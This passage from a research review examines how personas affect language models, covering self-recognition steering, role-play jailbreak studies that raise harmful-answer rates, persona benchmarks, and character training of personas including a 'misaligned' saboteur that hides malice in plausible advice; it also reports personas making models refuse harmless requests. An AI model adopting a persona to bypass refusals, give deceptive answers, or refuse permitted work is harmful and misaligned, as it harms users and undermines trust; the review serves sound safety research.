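The comparison between near and distant evaluators is based only on correlations. G. ran a steering experiment, but only with the default assistant as evaluator, on 20 of its own summaries and 20 by humans. Strong steering in the low-entropy direction made it claim summaries as its own at a rate of about 0.99, and steering the other way reduced the rate to about 0.05. Activations related to entropy can therefore affect the answers.

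Steering only the tokens before the summary raised the model's claims to have written human text from 0.16 to 0.71, while steering only the summary's own tokens, in either direction, reduced its claims to its own writing. A simple rule about low-entropy text would not predict these results. The experiment didn't steer any pirate or dragon personas, so it can't show whether a different mechanism applies to distant personas.

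G. also checked whether distance could help predict the claims of an evaluator left out of the analysis. The rule used own entropy for evaluators below a threshold distance and the default comparison for those above it, with the threshold fitted to the other evaluators. Predicted and actual claims had an average correlation of 0.47, and the typical error was 22% smaller than when always predicting the mean. Distance therefore helps choose a predictor, but much of the variation remains unexplained. The test also used the same authors throughout, so it did not measure accuracy on text by a new character.

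### Other models and other kinds of text

All the cross-persona results come from one model, and smaller models may not behave this way. G. followed a protocol that Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) developed in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. Their 8-billion-parameter model told its own news summaries from human ones only 57.2% of the time when shown one summary at a time from the same news collection. In paired tests, its answers correlated at most 0.16 with perplexity, a measure based on average surprise. G. and Lindsey likewise found that the entropy difference between a model's own text and other models' text was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

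Surprise also depends on what else is in the model's context. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026), perplexity separated Llama-3.1-8B's news summaries from human ones almost perfectly when the original prompt was present, but did no better than chance without it.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written particular texts, and GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek almost never said yes. If they answered that way under every persona, their matrices would have almost no variation to explain, and no predictor could do well.

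Models may also recognise their own text by its obvious features. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested models on pairs of computer programs and found that a model's accuracy in identifying its own had a correlation of 0.93 with how often its program was the longer one. When asked about one program at a time, five commercial models had a balanced accuracy of only 49% to 58%, where 50% is chance. Pirate summaries probably contain even plainer clues, such as nautical slang, while a single sentence from a slightly warmer assistant may contain none.

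St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models tend to claim text they consider better, and that their accuracy varies with the question format and the type of text. The pirate may claim the dragon's summaries because it considers them better. Asking each persona which summaries it prefers, as well as which it wrote, would help separate preference from recognition.

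## Villain role-play and what a model will do

A chat model that refuses a harmful request as the default assistant may answer it when playing another character. A prompt that exploits this is called a role-play jailbreak. Safety researchers have good reason to test such prompts with the worst characters they can find, since attackers will do the same. But readers can easily take the results as evidence about personas in general, including the mild ones a company might give its own assistant.

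### Ninety personas in 2023

In an early large study, *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to list well-known people in several categories, then checked the lists and adjusted them for variety. This gave them 69 public figures: 30 politicians from democracies, 15 dictators, 12 journalists, 6 businesspeople and 6 athletes. They added 12 common names from six countries and 9 plain descriptions, such as "a good person" and "a bad person".

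Deshpande and colleagues then asked each persona to say something bad about more than 120 subjects, such as countries, religions and professions. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 1, and they took the highest score from several answers on each subject. They also measured how often ChatGPT answered a request for toxic text instead of declining.

| Persona | Toxicity | Answered requests for toxic text |
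|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 59% |
| Athletes | 0.24 | 55% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The best-known result is that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic. That figure comes from descriptions such as "a terrible person", which scored 0.64 for toxicity, so it mostly shows that ChatGPT followed the instruction. With businessperson personas, ChatGPT was only about 1.4 times as toxic as it was with no persona.

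The dictators raise the average toxicity only slightly. Weighted by category size, the average for the 69 public figures is about 0.27, and it would be about 0.24 without the dictators. A panel without them would therefore have supported the same broad conclusion, that imitating public figures makes ChatGPT more toxic. But none of these personas is a subtle variation on the assistant, because the prompt told the model to copy the person's style and choice of words.

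The mildest persona, "a normal person", is the closest to a subtle variation. It raised toxicity by only 0.03, little more than the reported margin of 0.02 on each score. Its main effect, which toxicity scores alone would not show, was to nearly triple the share of requests for toxic text that ChatGPT answered.

Deshpande and colleagues also had a related OpenAI model estimate how likely each persona was to be "bad". These estimates correlated with toxicity at 0.7, which suggests that a persona's values matter. But the toxicity classifier rates how offensive a text sounds, so its scores also reflect manner. ChatGPT playing Muhammad Ali, who was famous for taunting his opponents, was about three times as toxic as ChatGPT without a persona, and it may simply have been imitating the way he talked.

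### Personas chosen because they comply

Lu and colleagues measured harmful answers directly in the same three models they used for the Assistant Axis, using role-play jailbreaks that other researchers published in 2023. The collection covers 44 kinds of harm, from academic cheating to disinformation, and pairs each with several personas likely to go along with it. Across 1,100 combinations of persona and question, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Without a persona, the same kinds of question produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The LLM judge's labels matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 samples, so judging errors can't explain such a large gap.

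This is a serious security problem, but it is weak evidence of what personas do in general. The people who built the collection wanted personas that would comply and had no use for ones that made the model more careful. If 50 of 1,000 possible characters raise the rate of harmful answers by 75 percentage points and the other 950 raise it by 1 point, the average increase is 4.7 points. A researcher who picks only from the 50 will measure an increase of 75 points, and would get the same result even if the other 950 made the model safer.

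Matching each persona with a question that suits it adds to the effect. An eco-extremist gets a question about disrupting businesses, and an embittered tutor gets one about cheating. The tutor persona might have little effect on answers about sabotage, but this test can't show that.

Researchers can also choose a persona that makes a model refuse more harmful requests. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on a standard set of jailbreaks from 53.2% to 70.9%. Someone who saw only that experiment might conclude that personas make models safer.

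The jailbreak collection is more useful for studying how the harm happens. Lu and colleagues reran it on Qwen and Llama with activation capping, which removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers without lowering performance on four tests of ability. Movement away from the default therefore contributes to the harm. But even with the lowest jailbreak success rate before capping, 65.3%, more than a quarter of the answers would still be harmful afterward, so capping was far from restoring the default's behaviour.

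### Harm and distance across 275 roles

Lu and colleagues also ran a test with a much fairer panel, the 275 ordinary and fantastical roles behind the Assistant Axis. The model first answered an unrelated question in its role, and the user then asked a harmful one. The researchers used ten opening questions per role, for a total of 2,750 openings, and paired each opening with 440 different harmful questions. They then compared the rate of harmful answers with the first answer's position on the axis.

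The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance from the default accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Openings near the assistant's end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, the role itself mattered, which is why the angel and demon had different rates of harmful answers despite being equally distant. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

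A simple invented panel shows how this could produce a moderate correlation. Suppose its personas are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 1, and half of those at every distance have harmful values. The personas with harmful values give harmful answers in proportion to their distance, and the others never do. The correlation between distance and harm is then 0.45, near the middle of the observed range. If only a quarter of the personas had harmful values, the correlation would fall to 0.28, although distance would affect each harmful persona exactly as before. The correlation therefore depends on the share of harmful personas in the panel as well as on how models work.

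The low rates near the default are reassuring for a slightly warmer or more sceptical assistant. But they apply to users who ask a harmful question plainly, not to users with a working jailbreak.

### Personascope's two scores

The demon and angel examples suggest that researchers should measure what a character does separately from how fully the model plays it. Berczi, Kim and colleagues released a tool for this, Personascope, in June 2026. It gives a model 30 test items and combines some of the results into two scores, each from 0 to 1.

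Persona-adoption depth has five components, including how often the model identifies itself as the persona, whether it admits to being an AI, and whether it stays in character when a user asks it to stop. Value drift has six components. Three concern harmful requests and measure how much less often the model refuses, whether it helps in character, and whether it gives way in a longer conversation. Two are scores for its answers to open-ended questions about values. The last is whether it makes up an in-character explanation for knowledge the persona shouldn't have, as when a model playing Voldemort insisted that it must have mastered the programming language Python on its travels.

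Berczi and colleagues' main personas were Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and, as a benign control, Marie Curie. They tested these on GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, setting each persona with a system prompt or with biographical examples placed before the question. For Voldemort and Stalin, they also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in two versions, a plain one and a "gated" one that takes on the persona only when a certain tag is present. The four versions of Voldemort on GPT-4.1 scored as follows.

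| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Gated fine-tuning, with the tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves in nearly the same way, as Voldemort or as Tom Riddle, his original name. When a user asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with biographical examples refused, as an ordinary assistant would, while the other three gave advice. Single answers can mislead, though, since the gated version gave harmful advice here but drifted no more overall than the version that refused.

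The wording of the system prompt also made a large difference. Three rewordings gave drift scores between 0.56 and 0.66, close to the original 0.64, but a prompt that only named the character gave a drift of 0.18, though its depth was still 0.85. By these scores, the model given that prompt adopted the identity more deeply than the plain fine-tuned model did but drifted less than half as far. A study that checked only whether the model called itself Voldemort would have treated all of these as the same persona.

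The choice of model can affect the results as much as the choice of villain. Claude Haiku 4.5 largely resisted the role. Under a system prompt, its adoption depth was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama, and it identified itself as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. It seldom refused the questions about identity and mostly answered them as the assistant. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is the likely reason. That is plausible, but they had no version of Claude without this training to compare.

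They also tested two personas they had not invented. Thor is a self-described AI that appeared in a British government study when models became broadly misaligned after training. Spiral is a persona with an elaborate, symbol-filled voice that GPT-4o can fall into. Thor's adoption depth was 0.51 and Spiral's was 0.81, yet each refused all 40 harmful requests. On two tests of values, where 100 is the most aligned score, Thor scored 75 and 85 and Spiral scored 96 and 94, while the most deeply adopted Voldemort persona scored 28.

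The 40 refusals are less evidence than they seem. Personascope has only five questions of this kind, so the 40 were probably eight answers to each. Even if all 40 were independent, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 7%. The Thor persona was also fairly shallow and soon gave way to the assistant's usual manner, so the refusals may have come from the assistant.

### What Personascope can't detect

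The Marie Curie persona reached a high adoption depth with almost no value drift. This doesn't show that benign characters leave a model's values unchanged, because the drift score measures almost nothing except harm. Five of its six components measure refusals or misaligned answers. If playing Curie made the model more patient or more devoted to research, its score could stay at zero. Berczi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters a lot for research on subtle characters, since such characters would mostly change a model's values in harmless ways.

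Curie is also the only benign character in the main panel, so any difference between her and Voldemort could help explain her low drift. A harmless wizard would have been a better comparison for Voldemort, and two more scientists would have shown whether Curie was typical.

Berczi and colleagues found no combination of model, persona and method with high drift and low adoption. They read this as a sign that behaviour doesn't change unless the model takes on the identity. But they set out to induce named characters, and every harmful one in the main panel is famous. The saboteur that Maiya and colleagues trained, which hides malice in ordinary-sounding advice, might well have shown high drift and low adoption, as might a model that became harmful through fine-tuning without adopting any name.

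Some of the early findings also shrank when Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones. The score for Voldemort's in-character explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.55. For personas gated by a tag, the rate at which the model acknowledged playing a role fell from 0.95 to 0.45. A measure that had seemed to show the gated version staying in character when asked to step out of it fell from 0.80 to zero. The headline scores use the open questions, which improved the tool, but a theatrical persona makes it easy to write questions that lead the model to answer theatrically.

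Most combinations also had only eight samples per test, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers, including its own. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar scores to the four Voldemorts in the table, with drift of 0.58 instead of 0.64 for the system prompt, but nobody repeated that check for the other characters. Berczi and colleagues' example of Voldemort's refusals weakening over a conversation is also weak evidence. The model refused a question about dangerous chemicals early on and later gave advice on suppressing the press, but it had also given such advice in a single turn, so the change of subject could explain the difference.

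### Ordinary roles under attack

Philosophy tutors and translators are closer than villains to the roles people ask models to play. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the jailbreak fixed and changed only the persona in the system prompt. Without a jailbreak, none of their personality prompts produced a harmful answer in any of seven models, but when the jailbreak was used, the persona could matter a great deal.

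Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts from a public, user-shared collection. Without a role, the attack succeeded 14% of the time. The roles' effects ranged from a drop of 10 percentage points with a performance engineer to a rise of 50 with a philosophy tutor. Out of 50 requests, that would mean 2 harmful answers with the engineer and 32 with the tutor. Neither role is a villain, and they could not explain the pattern from the content of the prompts. Ordinary personas can therefore have effects as large as those usually associated with villains, but the direction is hard to predict.

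The effect of a single persona is no easier to predict. A "conscientious" persona raised the success rates of three attacks on Llama-2-7B by 0, 4 and 56 points. The following results are for the same persona and the attack that produced the 56-point rise, tested on other models.

| Model | No persona | Conscientious | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 58% | +56 |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 14% | 0 |
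| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 76% | −12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 86% | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90% | −2 |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 92% | −6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94% | −2 |

Conscientiousness made five of the seven models slightly safer, and the median change is −2 points. The mean change is +4.3 points, which on its own would make conscientiousness look slightly dangerous. Four of the models already gave harmful answers at least 90% of the time, which left little room for any persona to make them worse. All seven are small, and some date from 2023, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current commercial models.

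Wording can also reverse the direction of a persona's effect. On Llama-2-13B, the original "agreeable" prompt reduced the success rate from 14% without a persona to 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. The order of the five personality traits stayed the same across paraphrases, and trait identity explained about 74% of the variation between prompts. The traits therefore do differ in their effects, but a single wording can't show whether a trait makes a model safer or less safe than the default.

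Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, tested newer small models with five adversarial roles, five benign roles and five personality traits. Benign roles and personality traits also changed whether models refused requests, both harmful and harmless. Cao counted how often a persona reversed the decision the model made without one, because an overall refusal rate can miss these changes. If a persona makes a model answer ten requests it would otherwise refuse, and refuse ten it would otherwise answer, the refusal rate stays the same.

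Personas reversed 12.4% of decisions on harmful requests in Llama-3.2-3B, 9.1% in Qwen3.5-4B and 18.1% in Gemma-4-E2B. On harmless requests, they reversed 11.4%, 21.0% and 20.3%, respectively. So users of a mildly altered assistant may be more likely to notice it refusing a harmless request than helping with a dangerous one, at least with Qwen and Gemma. These averages cover all 15 personas, five of which are adversarial, so the rates for benign personas alone could be lower.

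Any assigned role may weaken refusals a little, whatever the character is like. ChatGPT's "normal person" persona would fit this idea, as would *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), in which each of two personas sharply reduced refusals in classic psychology experiments. The paper limits its conclusion to those two personas and proposes testing a bare name with no traits attached. The safety monitor and the performance engineer show that not every role has this effect. Having a role may make the model somewhat more likely to depart from its usual answers, with the content of the role determining how those answers change.

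### Manner or values

A theatrical manner does not seem to be enough to make a model give harmful answers. If it were, a harmless character with a voice as strange as a villain's should also give them. Spiral is the best test of this in these studies, because it kept up its symbols while refusing. The angel is a rougher test, since it led to fewer harmful answers than the demon. The result for the bare name "Voldemort" supports the same conclusion, since the model took on most of the identity without most of the drift.

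Villains are a poor way to study harmful values because models often imitate a villain's manner but misrepresent the villain's values. *Too Good to be Bad* tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. An LLM judge scored how faithfully the models played them.

| Moral level | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
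| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the decline occurs between flawed heroes and egoists, and the further drop from egoists to villains is only 0.09. Researchers who compared only heroes with villains would have found the same overall drop and attributed it to villainy, even though ordinary selfishness accounts for most of it. The balanced panel was worth building because villains make up just 2.6% of the larger collection from which it was drawn.

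The models also tended to replace manipulation with open aggression. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had two scheming rulers shout insults and shove each other, when they should have tested each other with charm and veiled threats. A toxicity classifier would probably rate that scene as more toxic than the subtle version. Villain role-play can therefore overstate how malicious a model sounds, while making it seem less able to deceive somebody than it is.

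A character who doesn't take rules seriously can be about as dangerous as a malicious one, even without a dramatic voice. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 personas from standard personality traits, including narcissism and psychopathy. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 41.4% of requests when playing a persona that was simply low in conscientiousness, compared with 27.6% when playing the psychopath and 3.3% with no persona. Psychopathy led on the other three models, by 11 points on Gemma-3-27B but by only 1 to 3 points on the two Qwen models.

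This ranking holds only for personas set by prompts. When Li and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards high conscientiousness and high agreeableness, which together sound like a description of the default assistant, 81.8% of its answers were harmful, compared with 3.8% when a prompt set the same persona. In this model, the direction for conscientiousness points away from the direction associated with refusal, so adding it weakens refusals. Steering had no comparable effect on Gemma, where the rate of harmful answers stayed between 9.5% and 11.7% for every persona. Llama's harmful answers seem to result from how that model happens to arrange its activations, rather than from the persona's manner or values.

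For prompted characters, the evidence suggests that values affect what a model will do more than manner does, provided that "values" includes how much a character cares about rules. That makes villains a misleading guide to which assistants need testing. A developer is unlikely to release an assistant with a psychopath's persona, but might well want one that is more relaxed and less fussy. Li and colleagues used extreme versions of each trait to get a clear signal, so their 41.4% figure is not an estimate for such an assistant, though it is a good reason to test one before release.

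## Character training with eleven personas

A developer who wants a more relaxed assistant would probably train that character into the model rather than rely on a prompt. The traits developers say they train for are mild. Maiya and colleagues quote Anthropic's aim of encouraging traits "like curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness", and cite OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic has confirmed that it trained Claude models on a document explaining who Claude should be and why. Neither company has published its full method. In November 2025 Maiya and colleagues released an open version of character training and tested it on eleven personas, most of them far more conspicuous than curiosity.

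### From a list of statements to a character

The researchers first write about ten first-person statements, which they call a constitution. They then train a model in two stages, a method they tried on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

In preference training, a teacher model (GLM 4.5 Air) answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answers the same prompts without it. If *y*⁺ is the teacher's answer and *y*⁻ the student's own, training mainly reduces

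−ln σ(β[ln(*π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(*π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻))]),

where *π* is the probability the student gives to an answer, *π*₀ is the probability it gave before training, β is 0.1 and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity falls as the in-character answer becomes more likely relative to the ordinary one.

In the introspection stage, the student writes about its new character. It responds a thousand times to each of ten requests, such as to write a letter to an earlier version of itself, and produces 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tune it on all 12,000 texts.

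Preference training rewards every difference between the two answers, including those unrelated to the persona. GLM and Llama differ in vocabulary, length and layout even when neither is playing a persona. These differences hardly matter when the persona calls for rhyme, but if it calls for slightly more candor, the teacher's answer might differ from the student's mainly because another model wrote it. None of the eleven constitutions is neutral, so the experiment can't show how much the teacher's own habits contribute.

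Introspection training seems to make a persona more conspicuous, and so closer to a caricature. When asked for a haiku, the original Llama wrote about snow and moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after preference training, and produced "My thoughts are popcorn" only after introspection training.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished draft with some experiments unfinished, reports a related effect in one small Qwen model. The researchers trained 134 adapters (compact sets of changes to a model's weights), one for each personality adjective. All the introspection adapters shared a direction, and adding that direction to the original model raised the share of first-person, in-character answers from 0 to 46%. One answer that had begun by offering options for a message now began "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". If other models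 respond similarly, introspection could make even a mild character talk about itself too much.

### Where the eleven personas fall

The following placement is a judgement based on the published descriptions and sample answers, because Maiya and colleagues did not measure how far each persona is from the default.

| Place on the scale | Personas |
|---|---|
| Obvious in almost any answer | Poetic, sarcastic, remorseful (constantly apologising), impulsive, mathematical, sycophantic |
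| In between | Humorous, nonchalant, loving |
| Close to an ordinary assistant in manner | Flourishing, misaligned |

The flourishing persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's flourishing first. The misaligned persona is the saboteur described earlier, so it has an ordinary manner but unusual values. That leaves flourishing as the only persona close to the default in both manner and values, although a company could plausibly release the loving or humorous one too. The six obvious personas make up more than half of any average over the panel.

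### Asking the model to drop the role

To test how firmly each method establishes a character, Maiya and colleagues added eight different instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only.", to 500 prompts. A small language model, trained as a classifier, then predicted which of the eleven personas each answer came from.

Prompted personas often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steered personas held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training had the highest average across the models, and the full method did better than preference training alone.

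For a developer, resistance to these instructions is only sometimes desirable. A model asked for its real identity can reasonably answer as its trained character, but one that stays sarcastic when asked for a neutral tone is ignoring its user. Averaging over all eight instructions combines these two kinds of resistance.

Another test placed an ordinary answer by the original model at the start of the conversation. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's scores rose when training included introspection:

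| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

These are F1 scores, averaged over the eleven personas. For each persona,

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where precision *P* is the share of answers given that label which really came from the persona, and recall *R* is the share of the persona's answers that received the label.

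In this test, the classifier can easily identify a poetic persona because no other persona on the panel rhymes. A slightly candid assistant has no such marker, and the default assistant, which it most resembles, is not among the eleven personas the classifier must choose from.

Suppose each of the eleven models writes 100 answers, and each of the ten personas other than the flourishing one lapses into the default style in 30 of them. The classifier labels everything in that style "flourishing". Each of those ten personas has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.82. The flourishing model has a recall of 1 and a precision of 100/400, so its F1 is 0.40. If the classifier also labels every genuinely flourishing answer correctly, the flourishing model's F1 is 0.40 whether it kept its character or lost it completely. The average F1 over the panel still looks respectable, at 0.79.

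A better test for a mild persona would use a classifier to distinguish the trained model's answers from the original model's. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* found that drift back to the assistant often happens when the requested personality is present but too weak to overcome the default. This suggests that mild characters may be the first to disappear. An average dominated by poets and cynics could easily hide that loss, so separate scores for each persona would also help.

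### Training against prompting and steering

Maiya and colleagues also asked GLM 4.5 Air which of two in-character answers was more coherent. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. Character training won the following shares of these comparisons.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
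| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Preference training only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma was the exception, and its result is the most useful one for subtle characters. Training beat prompting on Gemma 56.5% of the time, with a standard error of 6.2 points, so the advantage could easily be chance. The researchers had the impression that prompted Gemma played its personas more realistically and with less exaggeration than the other two models. If that explains the result, training beats prompting mainly where prompting produces a caricature, and a developer who wants a slightly warmer assistant may gain little coherence from training.

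The judge was also the teacher model whose answers the trained models had learned to imitate, and it may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges could make their evaluation circular.

The comparison with steering depends on how strongly the models were steered. The researchers chose one steering constant for each model by hand (0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma), and a weaker setting might have produced calmer text. Steering has worked better in other studies. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a score of 9.60 for steering on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning. *The Steerable Self* found that steering small Llama models moved Big Five traits both up and down, and that stronger steering had larger effects.

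### What a persona costs in ability

Three of the eleven personas were also given standard ability tests, including MMLU, which measures knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions. All scores are percentages.

| Test and model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
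| MMLU, Gemma | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

On Llama, the misaligned persona lost 13.5 points on MMLU. The two kinder personas lost 3.3 and 2.1, which is within the sampling error of about 3.4 points on each score. Researchers who had trained only the misaligned persona would have found a loss five times the average for the other two, and might have concluded that character training damages a model's knowledge.

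The saboteur may have lost some points specifically because it was trained to give misleading answers. Its constitution describes giving information that looks plausible but "may ultimately mislead", and many of its training answers were subtly wrong. The Qwen version fits this explanation well, since it lost only 0.6 points on MMLU but 19.1 on TruthfulQA. It seems to have kept most of its knowledge while becoming much more likely to endorse misconceptions.

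Maiya and colleagues say that only the misaligned persona caused notable changes, but Qwen's other scores don't fully support this. Its flourishing and loving versions lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA, where the standard errors are close to 1. All three personas also raised Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, from 59.5 to between 67 and 70. Pronouns have no obvious connection with love or sabotage, so the training procedure is a more likely cause than the characters. None of the six obvious personas took these tests, so the results don't show whether a theatrical manner alone lowers ability.

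### Telling two kind characters apart

Asking a trained model to describe its own personality is a poor way to find out how training changed it. *Personality in weight space*, the website of the unpublished Qwen project, compares the self-reported traits of 100 adapters with the traits a judge saw in their answers. The correlation was −0.15 for agreeableness and 0.40 for extraversion.

Maiya and colleagues measured revealed preferences instead. A system prompt names two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. The model answers an ordinary user's request, and a judge decides which trait it chose. From 25,000 such choices, the researchers gave every trait an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Under it, the probability that a model prefers trait *A* to trait *B* is

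1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R* is a trait's score. A lead of 100 points means that the model chooses the trait about 64% of the time.

The flourishing and loving personas both moved Llama away from traits such as arrogance. The flourishing persona shifted it more towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving persona made it more contemplative and gentle. A reader might struggle to tell the two models apart from single answers. The preference test separates them because it combines small tendencies across many traits, so neither character needs a conspicuous voice.

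Each trait appears in about 333 of the 25,000 comparisons. If its opponents are equally popular, the standard error of its score is at best about 19 Elo points, or 27 for the difference between two models. A shift between models must therefore reach roughly 54 points to stand out, which corresponds to a choice rate rising from 50% to 58%. With 150 traits, seven or eight would pass that threshold by chance even if the two characters were identical. A researcher comparing two very similar assistants would need more comparisons or a short list of traits chosen in advance.

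Training with the loving constitution changed the models more than the persona's description suggests. The average correlation between the trait rankings of Llama, Qwen and Gemma rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after it, so the new character had largely replaced the differences between the three models. The method can tell two strongly trained characters apart even when both are kind, but nobody has shown that it can detect a light adjustment.

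### Turning a trait up and down

*Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026) modifies the open pipeline to train adapters of adjustable strength that amplify or suppress each of the Big Five traits. The adjusted model has weights *W* + *s*Δ, where *W* is the model's original weights, Δ is the change from an adapter, and *s* sets the strength of that change. Setting *s* to 0.5 applies half the change, and a negative *s* reverses it. Adding several adapters combines their traits. *Personality Vector* (2025) had already used scaled differences in weights to control the intensity of the same five traits.

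Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, Baines and colleagues found that scaling up an adapter generally strengthened its trait. The models kept their abilities at moderate adapter scales, and the effects of combined adapters were roughly additive. Changes in neuroticism also affected how frustrated a model sounded, and changes in agreeableness affected how sycophantic it was.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a mild character, but a monotonic effect need not be proportional to the persona's strength. Monotonicity rules out only one of the four hypothetical curves given earlier, the one that reverses. A mild persona could still have almost no effect or almost the full effect of a strong one.

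For small changes in weights, an adapter applied at scale *s* changes a measured behaviour by roughly *as* + *bs*². Suppose *a* and *b* are both 20, and the approximation holds up to *s* = 1. The full adapter then has an effect of 40 points. At a quarter of full strength, the effect is in the same direction but is only 5 + 1.25 = 6.25 points, about a sixth of the full effect rather than the quarter a developer might expect. Combining two adapters at scales *s* and *t* adds an interaction of roughly *cst*. When both are at a quarter of full strength, the interaction is a sixteenth of its full-strength size, so mild mixtures should be easier to predict than strong ones.

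Trait effects were much less additive in the unpublished project than in Baines and colleagues' work. Across ten mixtures of traits, the median deviation from the additive prediction was 53% of the predicted effect, mostly because traits that pull in opposite directions did not combine well. The two projects used different models and judges, so both findings may be right.

Side effects matter more than the shape of the curve if the target is a small change. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), a page from the same project, tested ten adapters trained from Baines and colleagues' own constitutions. It expressed each change as a share of the room left on the judge's scale, which is a sensible correction for traits that already score highly. Eight of the ten adapters moved their own trait most. The extraversion adapter raised extraversion by 64% of the available room, but it also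 raised agreeableness by 39% and lowered conscientiousness by 35%. If these effects shrank in proportion, the adapter at quarter strength would raise extraversion by 16% and lower conscientiousness by about 9%. Each figure comes from only 24 answers, so the smaller side effects could be noise.

An adapter meant to change nothing can still affect a model's behaviour. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter using a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. This control changed how often the model wrongly apologised to a mistaken user by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Anyone training a slightly more agreeable assistant needs such a control, because much of the trait's apparent effect could come from the training procedure.

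Studies of mild traits can also have the problems of a small panel. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a review of a weight-space study that AI agents wrote about five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. The reviewer objected that the traits looked hand-picked and that the results did not carry over when the study expanded to ten.

### Larger models and a quieter trait

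Maiya and colleagues trained only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied the pipeline to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. Their 15 personas were historical figures such as Darwin and general types from past eras. For each, they made the model assert something false that the persona would have believed, for example that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

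The character-trained Llama defended the claim 62.3% of the time, compared with 14.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers. Sturgeon and colleagues also measured whether the model's activations represented such statements as true, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Character training raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by 0.12, compared with 0.05 for ordinary fine-tuning.

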